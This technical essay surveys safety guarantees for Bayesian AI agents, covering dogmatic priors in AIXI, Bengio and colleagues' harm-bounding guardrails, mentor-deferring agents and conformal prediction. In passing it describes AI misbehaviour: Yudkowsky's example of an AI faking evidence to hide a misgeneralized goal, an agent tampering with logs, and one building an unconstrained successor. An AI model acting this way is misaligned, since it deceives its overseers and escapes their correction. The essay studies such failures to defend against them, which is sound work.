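But for rare disasters, the prior weights matter as much as they do for any Bayesian. If the worst outcome on a running server is worth −100 instead of 0, the agent shuts the server down when the hostile hypothesis has a weight of 1% but leaves it on at 0.5%.

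## Safety guarantees for Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesian agents combine a prior with worst-case reasoning. Some researchers instead use ordinary Bayesian agents, which have a single distribution over worlds, and try to prove them safe.

### What a prior is good for

Suppose the company's agent could run a script it has never run before, which would save 10 units of work if it is harmless and lose 1,000 if it destroys data. Because 2% of similar scripts at other companies destroyed data, the agent estimates the risk at 2%. The expected value of running the script is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −10.2, so the agent should not run it.

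Suppose the agent can first test the script on a copy of the server, and the test always reveals the danger. The agent would then run the script only if it is harmless. Its expected gain would be 9.8 units, so the test is worth up to 9.8. If the risk were 0.1%, running the script untested would have an expected value of about 9, and the test would be worth only 1 unit.

A PAC bound can't provide these numbers, because without trials of the script, it can't rule out any failure rate. A maximin agent may accept a loss to avoid information, as with the tagged folders. The Bayesian agent measures gains, dangers and the value of information on one scale, and can use knowledge from elsewhere when it has no data of its own. But every number in the example depends on the 2%.

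### Priors that keep an agent from exploring

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Because the class is so large, the designer hardly has to worry about leaving out the true environment. But a program's length depends on the programming language. This matters little for pure prediction, since changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such protection.

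Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built for any computable policy, such as "always use backup service A". The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The remaining weight is on an ordinary mixture of all computable worlds.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure of the punishing world and rewards run from 0 to 1. Deviating then has an expected value of at most about 0.01. The agent will stay with service A as long as it expects more than that from A, even if service B would earn 1 every time. The punishing world and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions until the agent deviates, so the agent never sees evidence of its mistake and stays 99% sure.

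For any computable policy, however bad, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly like that policy in every environment. Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, under which an agent with a fixed lifetime regards all actions as equally good. They concede that this prior is unnatural, since it requires a language in which every program is longer than the agent's lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from acting at all.

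These priors show that a universal prior guarantees very little by itself, although nobody would choose them on purpose. A bad prior in a PAC-Bayes bound produces a visibly wide margin, but an agent with the dogmatic prior can predict the results of its own actions perfectly, so its record does not reveal the problem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can reduce the problem. But exploration brings back the danger of irreversible errors. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen cite a proof that an agent is guaranteed to eventually learn to act optimally in general environments only if it tries every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

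### Confident in the wrong theory

Misspecification causes a different kind of failure, in which the agent can become nearly certain of a false theory. Suppose a backup service has a 50% chance of working each day, but the agent considers only two theories, that the chance is 70% or that it is 30%. Each day the service works multiplies the odds in favor of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each day it fails divides them by 7/3. The agent has a 62% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of these false theories after 100 days, and a 96% chance after 10,000 days.

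The theory the agent favors also keeps changing, because the log odds follow a random walk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind to show that a posterior may never converge when the true theory has zero prior probability.

### Bounding harm with a cautious theory

The main question is whether a guardrail can block dangerous actions when nobody knows which theory is true. A theory here is a complete account of how the observations arise and gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The guardrail rejects any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

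Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of equally credible experts, one of whom is right. A vote fails if that expert is in the minority. The highest forecast of harm is always at least as high as the right expert's, but it may come from an expert whose theory the data have almost ruled out. They therefore look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

One theorem for independent data concerns choosing the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. If the true theory has positive prior weight, it eventually has the highest posterior. From then on, the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's, because a theory with a lower posterior and a lower harm probability would have a smaller product. The theorem gives no general figure for how much data this takes.

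When the data aren't independent, as is usual for an agent, the posterior may never concentrate on the true theory. But by Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability stays above δ times its prior probability at all times.

The engineer ranks the theories from most to least probable and shortlists each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory is on her shortlist at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. When the true theory is on the shortlist, the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory is an upper bound on the true risk.

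### An example with three theories

Suppose the agent proposes a command whose chance of destroying data is 0.01% under a "safe" theory, 2% under a "fragile" theory and 50% under a "trapped" theory. Each theory starts with a prior of one third. The data then arrive in independent batches, each of which is 10 times as likely under the safe theory as under the fragile one, and 90 times as likely as under the trapped one. The last two columns use an α of 1.6% and 0.3%, just under the limits for 95% and 99% confidence:

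| Batches | Posterior (safe, fragile, trapped) | Average risk | Risk under the cautious theory | Shortlist bound, 95% | Shortlist bound, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.69% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 99%, 0.99%, 0.012% | 0.036% | 2% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 3 | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.0001% | 0.012% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

After one batch, a guardrail with a 1% threshold would allow the command if it used the average risk. The trapped theory has a posterior of only 1%, but multiplying that by its 50% risk gives 0.5%, the largest product of the three theories. The cautious rule therefore puts the risk at 50% and blocks the command.

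The 95% shortlist has dropped the trapped theory by this point. If that theory were true, the 2% bound would be wrong, but data this misleading would occur at most 5% of the time. The cautious rule has no such limit on how often it errs. If the trapped theory were true, the rule's estimates after the second and third batches would be far too low, and the theorem wouldn't apply yet because the true theory wouldn't have the highest posterior.

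### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list, which the agent had to infer, determined which features affected an arm's average reward. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. They tested each guardrail for 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps.

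A guardrail that used the true theory almost eliminated deaths when its risk threshold was low enough. At a threshold of 10%, deaths were common, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk are fatal 93% of the time. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior allowed no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones.

The results for the shortlist depended heavily on α. The guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was near 1, and deaths were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths but also little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious rule for independent data was about as restrictive as a shortlist with a low α, though its assumptions didn't hold here.

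The theorem applies only at the restrictive end of this range. With 1,024 equally likely lists, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%. The experiment therefore supports the bound but doesn't show that it works better than simple averaging in practice.

Observations may also fail to reveal harm. One theory might define harm as the destruction of data, and another as a log entry reporting that destruction. The two theories make the same predictions while the log is accurate, so observations from that period cannot distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both on the shortlist. The guardrail can then block a first attempt to tamper with the log, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

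### Can anyone check realizability?

Both theorems require the true theory to have positive prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can check this independently of the guarantee, because doing so would require verifying that one of the system's theories describes the world correctly in every detail relevant to harm. Anyone who could verify that would already have solved most of the problem that the bound addresses.

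This objection is strong but not quite decisive. An engineer can believe that a class contains the truth without knowing which member is true, and a very large class makes that belief more plausible. But a very large class also leaves most theories with very little prior weight. Suppose each extra bit in a theory's program halves its prior weight, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits. For 95% confidence, α must then be below 10⁻³⁰². The shortlist would include theories with almost no support from the data, and for any given command, some of them would probably predict that it is fatal.

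The critic also writes that the bound has no fallback if realizability fails. Bengio and colleagues do offer a partial fallback for independent data, where the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But this result does not bound harm, and the theory closest to the truth overall can be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

For example, suppose the agent destroys data once in 10,000 actions. Under theory A, the rate is one in a million. Theory B has the right rate but is slightly worse at predicting routine log entries, which are on average 0.1% less likely under B than under A. After 20,000 actions and two deletions, the deletions favor B by a factor of 10,000. Everything else in the log favors A by a factor of about 3.5 billion, so the odds are about 350,000 to one for A. More data will make the agent more confident in a deletion rate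 that is 100 times too low.

### Pessimism with a mentor

A guardrail may reject nearly every useful action if it retains many theories that predict harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could help. Cohen and Hutter had already designed an agent that learns from such a mentor in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

Their agent selects world models in descending order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. After the first batch in the three-theory example, an agent with β = 95% would plan for the safe and fragile theories, and one with β = 99.5% would plan for all three.

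Such an agent won't explore, so it needs a rule for when to ask the mentor for help. At each step it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero. They also show that for any class of events that a program can recognize within set computing limits, the designer can choose the world models and β so that the agent probably never causes such an event unless the mentor has already caused one. The designer doesn't have to say which events are bad. However, they don't prove a rate for the performance result, so the agent could take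 any amount of time to catch up with its mentor.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is simpler, and they prove a rate for it. The rewards it actually receives lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

If the agent gives probability q to a permanent reward of −L, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. This falls to −1 when q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.1% if L is 1,999. Two triggers hand control to a mentor:

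- The agent's expected value is −1 or less. A mentor then acts for one step.
- A random draw comes up, with a probability of t^(−1/3) at step t. A randomly chosen mentor then acts for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from it.

The stretches of mentor control lengthen slowly while the chance of starting one falls, so the fraction of time mentors are in charge shrinks to zero, but only gradually. With a discount factor of 0.99, a stretch at step one million lasts about 230 steps and the chance of starting one is 1% per step, so mentors are still in charge about 70% of the time. This falls to about 26% at step one billion.

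The performance theorem counts the steps at which some mentor would outperform the agent by at least ε. Over T steps, this number grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so the share of such steps goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the prior gives the true world positive weight. Its constants grow with L. If L is 1,999, one term of the underlying bound exceeds the largest possible total until the agent has taken about 10²² steps.

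The safety theorem covers events that a short program can detect from the agent's history. If the shortest such program has K bits and L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent won't cause the event before a mentor has. The universal prior includes worlds that behave normally until the event happens and then give a reward of −L forever. Describing such a world takes only about K more bits than describing the normal world, so its weight stays at roughly 2^(−K) times the normal world's, and no observation before the event can rule it out. If L is large enough, an action that would cause the event has an expected value of −1 or less, so the agent doesn't take it.

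The dogmatic prior also relies on a threat that experience can't refute, but that threat protects one arbitrary policy. Here the threat applies to every simple event that hasn't happened yet, and the mentors do the exploring. The safety proof is stronger than the harm bound in that it depends only on what the universal prior contains, not on how much weight that prior gives the true world.

But L has to double with each extra bit needed to define the event. For a 20-bit event, L must be about a million times the constant factor 2^C, and for a 100-bit event, about 10³⁰ times that factor. "The agent has deleted files that no backup contains" would probably take far more than 100 bits to define from raw logs. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, either. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, but they haven't tested the agent.

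They list other limitations too. The agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors can't. The mentors must be safe even in situations that another policy created. And the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who later takes over may be unable to stop it.

### Three agents that defer

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies a much smaller set of worlds. The agent knows its environment is one of a finite number of Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states. Some of these states may be traps, where regret grows linearly. To avoid them, the agent can delegate any action to an adviser.

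| Agent | Worlds it considers | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Any countable class that contains the true world | Eventually matches the mentor, with no rate | Probably never the first to cause an event in a chosen class |
| Golden Handcuffs | All computable worlds | Falls clearly short of a mentor on fewer than about T^(2/3+ε) of T steps | Never the first to cause a simple enough event |
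| Delegative agent | Finitely many finite Markov decision processes | A regret bound despite traps | Comes from the regret bound, since an avoidable trap makes regret linear |

The first two designs cover almost any world but are far too slow to run. The delegative agent relies on a short list of finite models, which is simple enough to write down but can't describe a company's servers and the people who use them. The agents that ask for help without a prior have a similar weakness, because they need a measure of which situations are alike, while a Bayesian agent has to get that knowledge from its prior.

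### Training a predictor to be honest

Agents built from neural networks only approximate a posterior, and training could produce a network that approximates it dishonestly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) analyzes this danger for "Scientist AI", a proposed system that estimates the probability that statements are true and has no goals of its own.

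The design has two main safeguards. First, the training data separates facts from claims. A web page that calls a drug safe becomes the statement "this page called the drug safe", and the predictor estimates whether the claim is true. This should teach the predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail also withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

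The theorem concerns predictors that would still be dangerous behind this guardrail. At any point in training,

> probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Training loss measures how far a predictor is from the true posterior. Among randomly initialized predictors with the same loss, some share are dangerous, and R is the largest such share at any level of loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

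The proof takes a few lines because the assumption about C already implies nearly all of the result. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem doesn't establish independence, and neural networks often make correlated errors. If a single misunderstanding causes all 10,000 errors and 1% of predictors have it, R is 1%.

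The argument for a small C is that training doesn't directly favor dangerous predictors if it ignores the effects of their answers. This is plausible but unproven. No one can compute C or R in practice, either. Random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones, so sampling them reveals little about the levels of loss that matter. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that a search for dangerous predictors could disprove a claim that R is small but couldn't prove it.

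The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what is true. The safety of a system guided by that posterior is a separate assumption, and the argument that the posterior is accurate again requires the class of models to contain a correct one. The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. For example, it wouldn't count a predictor as dangerous for approving a cleanup script that wipes a home directory if nothing in the predictor's data suggested that the script would do so.

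## The assumptions that take the place of a prior

A Bayesian safety theorem usually needs a prior that includes the true world. Bayesians have long replied to anyone hoping to avoid this requirement that every sensible decision rule already behaves as if it had a prior. This argument rests on the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s.

### The complete class theorem

A rule's risk in a world is its expected loss there. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any world and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. It is Bayes for a prior if no other rule has lower average risk under that prior.

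Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, treated the case with finitely many worlds and decisions. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state the result for finitely many worlds, finite losses and rules that may randomize:

- Every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior.
- Every rule that is Bayes for a prior with positive weight on every world is admissible.

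Suppose the company's agent finds an old folder that is either a duplicate or the only copy. Archiving a duplicate has a loss of 10, deleting an only copy has a loss of 100, and the other two combinations have none. The agent can also run a scan that identifies the folder correctly 90% of the time. That gives four rules:

| Rule | Risk if duplicate | Risk if only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 0 | 100 |
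| Delete if the scan finds a duplicate, otherwise archive | 1 | 10 |
| Always archive | 10 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of what the scan suggests | 9 | 90 |

The second rule dominates the fourth. The first three rules are admissible, and each is a Bayes rule for a range of priors. Always deleting is best if the chance of an only copy is below 1.1%, following the scan is best between 1.1% and 47%, and always archiving is best above that.

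### A proof for two worlds

Each rule corresponds to a point whose horizontal coordinate is its risk in the first world and whose vertical coordinate is its risk in the second. An agent that tosses a weighted coin to choose between two rules gets a point on the line segment between their points, so the points for all rules form a convex set R.

Take an admissible rule with risks (x\*, y\*), and let Q be the set of points strictly below it on both axes. No rule has a point in Q, because that rule would dominate. Q is convex too, so a straight line separates it from R. In other words, there are numbers a, b and c, with a and b not both zero, such that

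> ax + by ≥ c for every point in R, and ax + by ≤ c for every point in Q.

Neither a nor b can be negative, because Q extends without limit to the left and downward, and a negative a or b would make ax + by exceed c somewhere in Q. The point (x\*, y\*) belongs to R and lies on the edge of Q, so ax\* + by\* = c. Dividing a and b by their sum gives weights that add up to 1. With those weights as the prior, no rule has a lower average risk than the admissible rule, so the admissible rule is Bayes.

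The second half of the theorem is easier to prove. If the prior gives every world positive weight, a rule that dominated the Bayes rule would have a lower average risk. This is impossible because a Bayes rule has the lowest average risk by definition. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) use similar geometry for any finite number of worlds in *Bayes with No Shame*.

With infinitely many worlds, the theorem needs extra conditions. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives a version for a compact set of worlds in which each rule's risk varies continuously from world to world. Without such conditions, an admissible rule need not be Bayes. Duanmu and Roy give the example of the average of measurements with normally distributed errors, which is admissible but only a limit of Bayes estimates under increasingly wide priors.

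*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that in sequential forecasting, for any set of worlds, some Bayesian mixture of countably many of them does at least as well as any given forecaster. But usually no forecaster is admissible, because mixing a forecaster equally with one more world makes it perfect in that world in the long run without raising its average loss elsewhere.

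### Least favorable priors

To minimize the worst-case risk for the folder, a designer can have the agent randomize. If it follows the scan 53% of the time and otherwise archives the folder without looking at the scan, its risk is 5.3 in both worlds. This is the minimax rule, and it is also a Bayes rule for a prior that assigns 47% probability to the folder being the only copy.

Such a prior is called least favorable, because even the best rule for it has a higher average risk than the best rule for any other prior. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) proves that a Bayes rule is minimax if its average risk under its prior equals its largest risk. Any other rule's largest risk is at least its average risk under that prior, which is at least the Bayes rule's average risk, and this equals the Bayes rule's largest risk. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes the problem as a game in which an adversary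 picks the world. In finite games like this, the best strategies are mixed, and the adversary's mixed strategy is a prior.

Hoff works out the least favorable prior for a failure rate. With n trials and squared error as the loss, it is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), and the minimax estimate after r failures is

> (r + √n/2) / (n + √n).

For the agent's 10,000 test actions, the prior is Beta(50, 50), which gives a 95% chance that the agent destroys data in 40% to 60% of its actions. After 10,000 actions with no data destroyed, the estimated failure rate is still about 1 in 200, about 16 times the upper limit from the zero-failure bound. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the estimate's expected squared error is about 2,500 times that of the observed failure rate. If the true rate is one half, the estimate's expected squared error is 2% lower than that of the observed rate.

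### A prior nobody has to believe

The least favorable prior is centered on a failure rate of one half, but nobody who thought an agent destroyed data half the time would bother to test it. The prior also changes with the number of trials. It is Beta(5, 5) for 100 trials, although the agent's failure rate p doesn't depend on how many tests the engineer plans. The prior depends on the loss function too. Hoff shows that dividing the squared error by p(1 − p) makes the observed failure rate minimax and the uniform prior least favorable.

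So the minimax guarantee holds whether or not the designer has the matching belief. In the folder example, the risk is 5.3 in either world. The equivalence is still a useful check on the rule. A designer who thinks that 2% of such folders are only copies can see that the minimax rule is tuned for 47%. Under her estimate, following the scan has an average loss of 1.2, less than a quarter of the minimax rule's.

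The theorem also gives a Bayesian little reason for confidence. "Always delete" is admissible, since no other rule has zero risk when the folder is a duplicate. An agent can therefore meet Wald's standard of admissibility and still delete the folder whenever it is the only copy.

The essay *Complete Class* nevertheless prefers Wald's theorem to the better-known arguments from betting losses or preference axioms, as a more purely consequentialist foundation. This is a fair point, because Wald compares rules only by their consequences in each world. But the theorem only supports having some prior and doesn't determine which one.

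### The exchange of 2014

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt's main complaint about the theorem is that it shows a better Bayesian rule exists but not how to find it. He compares admissible rules to local optima, many of which are bad, and would rather have a rule that is close to the best than one that is locally optimal but poor. Minimax methods at least produce a specific rule with a known worst case.

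Steinhardt is also unimpressed by Dutch book arguments, in which an agent with incoherent beliefs accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He thinks matching reality matters more than internal consistency. As an example, he imagines telling a trader whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars to first check that no subset of its trades loses money.

His positive case rests on regret bounds like Hedge's. He also thinks the assumptions behind such methods are clearer. A frequentist assumes that at least one model in a class has a low error and promises an error not much higher. A Bayesian assumes that the data came from the prior. This is rarely true, so when Bayesian methods work anyway, their success must depend on some other assumption.

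Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in the comments that Bayesianism is the background theory that explains why any method works, including frequentist ones, rather than a toolbox. In his view, an algorithm's speed is no evidence against Bayesianism, but a case where Bayesian reasoning gives the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge would be.

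Yudkowsky then gave an example from AI safety, in which a self-improving AI has learned to maximize smiles and has so far done so only by making people happy. Once it is clever enough, it realizes that its designers have generalized wrongly from its behavior, and it fakes evidence to keep them from noticing. When it has the technology, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky called this the context change problem and doubted that any guarantee based on past good behavior could deal with it. He preferred an AI that is uncertain about what its programmers want and asks them when the answer is worth the trouble.

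Steinhardt doubted that a truly intelligent agent would fail in this way, but he sketched a solution: an online learner with an extra action, "query programmer", that always carries the same small penalty. The agent would ask whenever it was appreciably uncertain and would become independent over time. He admitted that the sketch needed a way to limit the regret of the other actions.

Steinhardt also argued that Bayesians have the same problem. Without any assumptions, an agent can't rule out that moving a speck of dust would blow up the universe. For any program that describes the world, a slightly longer one behaves identically until the agent's next decision and then produces a severe penalty. A Bayesian gives the longer program a low prior probability, but he thought this distracts from the question of which assumptions people are willing to make.

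Yudkowsky's objection applies in full to PAC bounds and conformal prediction. Switching an AI from a sandbox to full access is enough to break their guarantees, even if the AI is not a deceptive superintelligence. Later theorems about asking a mentor for help prove something like what Steinhardt sketched, but they require a measure of which situations are alike, and an AI that fakes evidence would make the dangerous situation look like the old ones. A Bayesian agent handles the switch to full access only if its prior already includes a theory under which that switch matters.

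### Comparators and the no-free-lunch theorem

Another commenter objected that regret bounds only move the structural assumption from the designer's choice of prior to her choice of advisers.

A designer who wants to assume nothing about T yes-or-no outcomes needs an adviser for each of the 2ᵀ possible sequences. Hedge's bound is then 0.59 expected mistakes a round, which is worse than the 0.5 from tossing a coin.

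A better algorithm would not help her. If all 2ᵀ sequences have equal weight, then whatever has happened so far, half of the remaining sequences continue with "yes" and half with "no", so every learner is wrong in half the rounds on average. For each learner, some sequence therefore causes at least T/2 expected errors, and because one of the advisers predicts that sequence perfectly, the learner's regret is at least 0.5 per round.

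This is a sequential form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Every learning algorithm has the same error on inputs it hasn't seen when that error is averaged over all possible ways that inputs could determine outputs. So any learner that does better than chance in some worlds does worse than chance in others.

Learning becomes possible when the designer leaves some sequences out. If she includes only those that switch between "yes" and "no" at most ten times in 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound falls to 0.06 a round. With up to 1,000 switches, it is 0.40. But the bound guarantees little if the true sequence switches far more often than any adviser's.

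Bayesians face the same choice. A uniform prior over all sequences gives a 50% chance that the next action destroys data, even after 10,000 actions that destroyed none. A uniform prior over a fixed failure rate gives a chance of 1 in 10,002. Both priors look neutral, but only the second assumes that the future will resemble the past. Neutral-looking priors can also mislead when samples are small. *When Ignorance is Bliss* shows that, for a large class of these priors, an agent may make worse decisions after updating on an observation than if it had ignored it.

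The commenter went further and called a list of models a crude prior, since it can only include or exclude each model. Designers can refine it by giving the advisers unequal weights. Steinhardt does this with all computer programs, giving longer ones less weight, much as AIXI's prior does. He adds that for one measure of error, the resulting method is ordinary Bayesian updating.

That measure is log loss, −ln q, where q is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With a learning rate of 1, Hedge multiplies each adviser's weight by q, exactly as Bayes' rule does. The weighted mixture gives the whole sequence at least wᵢ times the probability that adviser i gives it, where wᵢ is that adviser's starting weight. Its total log loss therefore exceeds adviser i's by at most

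> ln(1/wᵢ),

whatever the data. For a weight of one in a billion this is about 21 in total, or 0.002 a round over 10,000 rounds. So the same calculation has two readings. A Bayesian treats the weights as beliefs, while a frequentist needs only the inequality, which holds even if every adviser is wrong.

### What the designer has to supply

Every guarantee asks the designer for something that data alone can't provide:

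| Guarantee | What the designer supplies | Can she check it? | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC bound | A sampling scheme: independent trials that resemble future use | Partly, by comparing test cases with live ones | The certificate can be false although the record is clean |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration cases exchangeable with new ones | Partly, with betting tests, after some delay | The sets miss more often than promised |
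| Conformal Policy Control | A safe policy, and contexts whose distribution stays the same | The policy's risk, with as many trials as any other policy needs | Average loss can exceed the target |
| Regret bound | A comparator class and the largest possible loss | In hindsight, if she can see what each comparator would have lost | With poor comparators, the bound holds but the agent does badly |
| Asking for help | A safe mentor, a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and a similarity measure | The mentor's record, slowly; the similarity measure, hardly at all | The agent acts alone in a dangerous case that looks familiar |
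| Maximin | A credal set | Some of its limits, with data | If too narrow, the promised value is false; if too wide, the agent may never learn |
| Bayesian harm bound | A prior with positive weight on the true theory | Not directly, though she can test its predictions | The agent can grow confident in a false theory |

The assumptions in the top rows are the easiest to check. An outsider can ask how the engineer chose the test cases and whether those cases match live use, without seeing the agent's code. The similarity measure is about as hard to inspect as a prior.

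Some errors are also easier to notice than others. If the comparators are poor, losses accumulate visibly. But a bad sampling scheme or a prior that excludes the truth can go unnoticed until the first disaster, which is worse than a visible failure when mistakes are irreversible.

### Bayesian scores with conformal calibration

A designer can also use a prior without making the guarantee depend on it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes conformal prediction with scores computed from the probability density that a Bayesian model gives each outcome. The prediction set contains every outcome whose density is above a threshold set using held-out cases. Coverage holds even if the model is wrong. If the model is right and some technical conditions hold, the sets also have the lowest Bayes risk of any with the same coverage.

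Suppose a cleanup script deletes 10 gigabytes on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the amounts follow a normal distribution. A good model's 90% interval runs from 6.7 to 13.3 gigabytes. A second model has an overconfident prior from another company's servers and still expects 4 gigabytes, with the same standard deviation. Its 90% interval, from 0.7 to 7.3, contains the true amount only 9% of the time. Conformal calibration on many past runs restores 90% coverage by widening this interval to between 0 and 12.6 gigabytes, which is about twice the width of the good model's interval because of the bad prior.

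The bad model also changes which cases the interval misses. Half the misses are unusually small deletions with the good model, but with the bad one every miss is an unusually large deletion, the kind the company worries about. So a bad prior makes the interval less precise without lowering its average coverage, but it can still concentrate the misses where they do the most damage.

Holding back cases for calibration leaves less data for fitting the model. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) avoids this by using every case for both fitting and calibration. The method adds each possible outcome of the new case to the data in turn, and keeps that outcome in the prediction set if it fits about as well as the real cases do. Refitting the model each time would be slow, so the method reuses samples from the existing posterior, giving more weight to those that make the added outcome likely. It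 also handles hierarchical models, in which the data fall into groups, such as one for each server.

Calibration doesn't repair the underlying forecasts. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that satisfying one criterion, such as admissibility or coverage, does not imply satisfying another. The model that expects 4 gigabytes may well be admissible, since it is Bayes, but its intervals almost always miss. Conversely, a conformal prediction set could have perfect coverage throughout while another forecast in the same system is inadmissible. For example, a forecaster who uses the observed failure rate gives the next failure a probability of zero after 10,000 clean actions, so one failure would have infinite log loss. Polson and Zantedeschi show that a forecast that first adds half a failure and half a success to the record dominates this one, and here it gives a probability of about 1 in 20,000.

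### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) connects the two schools more closely. Bayesian quadrature estimates the area under a curve from a few known points, treating the rest of the curve as uncertain. Here, the curve plots a system's possible losses from smallest to largest along an axis from 0 to 1, and the area under it is the expected loss.

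The n calibration losses are heights on this curve, but their positions along the axis are unknown. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the positions behave like n random cuts in a stick of length one, whatever that distribution is. Snell and Griffiths assume the worst about the curve between the cuts, so that each piece of the stick takes the higher of the losses at its two ends, and the last piece takes the largest possible loss, B. This gives an upper bound on the expected loss:

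> L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + … + Uₙℓₙ + Uₙ₊₁B.

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses in increasing order, and U₁ to Uₙ₊₁ are the random lengths of the pieces. Each piece has an average length of 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is the sum of the losses plus B, divided by n + 1. Conformal risk control keeps this mean below α, so the formula covers split conformal prediction too.

The full distribution of L⁺ gives the PAC figure as well as the conformal figure, which is its mean. For the agent's 10,000 clean actions with B = 1, L⁺ is the length of the last piece, and the chance that it exceeds b is (1 − b)ⁿ. The mean is about 1 in 10,000, and the 95% limit is about 3 in 10,000, the same as the zero-failure bound.

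Snell and Griffiths tested the difference on photographs that each contain several kinds of object, using 1,000 calibration images and 10,000 random splits of the data. Conformal risk control exceeded the target risk in 44% of splits, which doesn't violate its guarantee because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. Requiring L⁺ to stay below the target with 95% probability reduced the share of splits over the target to 5%, and the average prediction set grew only from 2.93 labels to 3.04. An older method based on Hoeffding's inequality never exceeded the target, but its prediction sets averaged 3.57 labels. In a simulation with only ten calibration cases, the new method was much more cautious than necessary, exceeding the target in 0.1% of trials instead of the permitted 5%.

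Snell and Griffiths present their limit as valid for any prior over the curve, but it can't be valid in the ordinary sense for every prior. One of the stubborn priors from the vacuous credal set puts 99.995% probability on a loss rate of 1 in 1,000 actions. After 10,000 clean actions, that rate still has about even odds under this prior, whereas the formula leaves at most a 5% chance of any rate above 3 in 10,000. The results differ because the method uses the same distribution for the positions of the cuts in the stick after the losses are seen as before. A full Bayesian with that prior would revise the distribution, taking the clean record as a sign that the cuts happened to miss the dangerous end of the stick.
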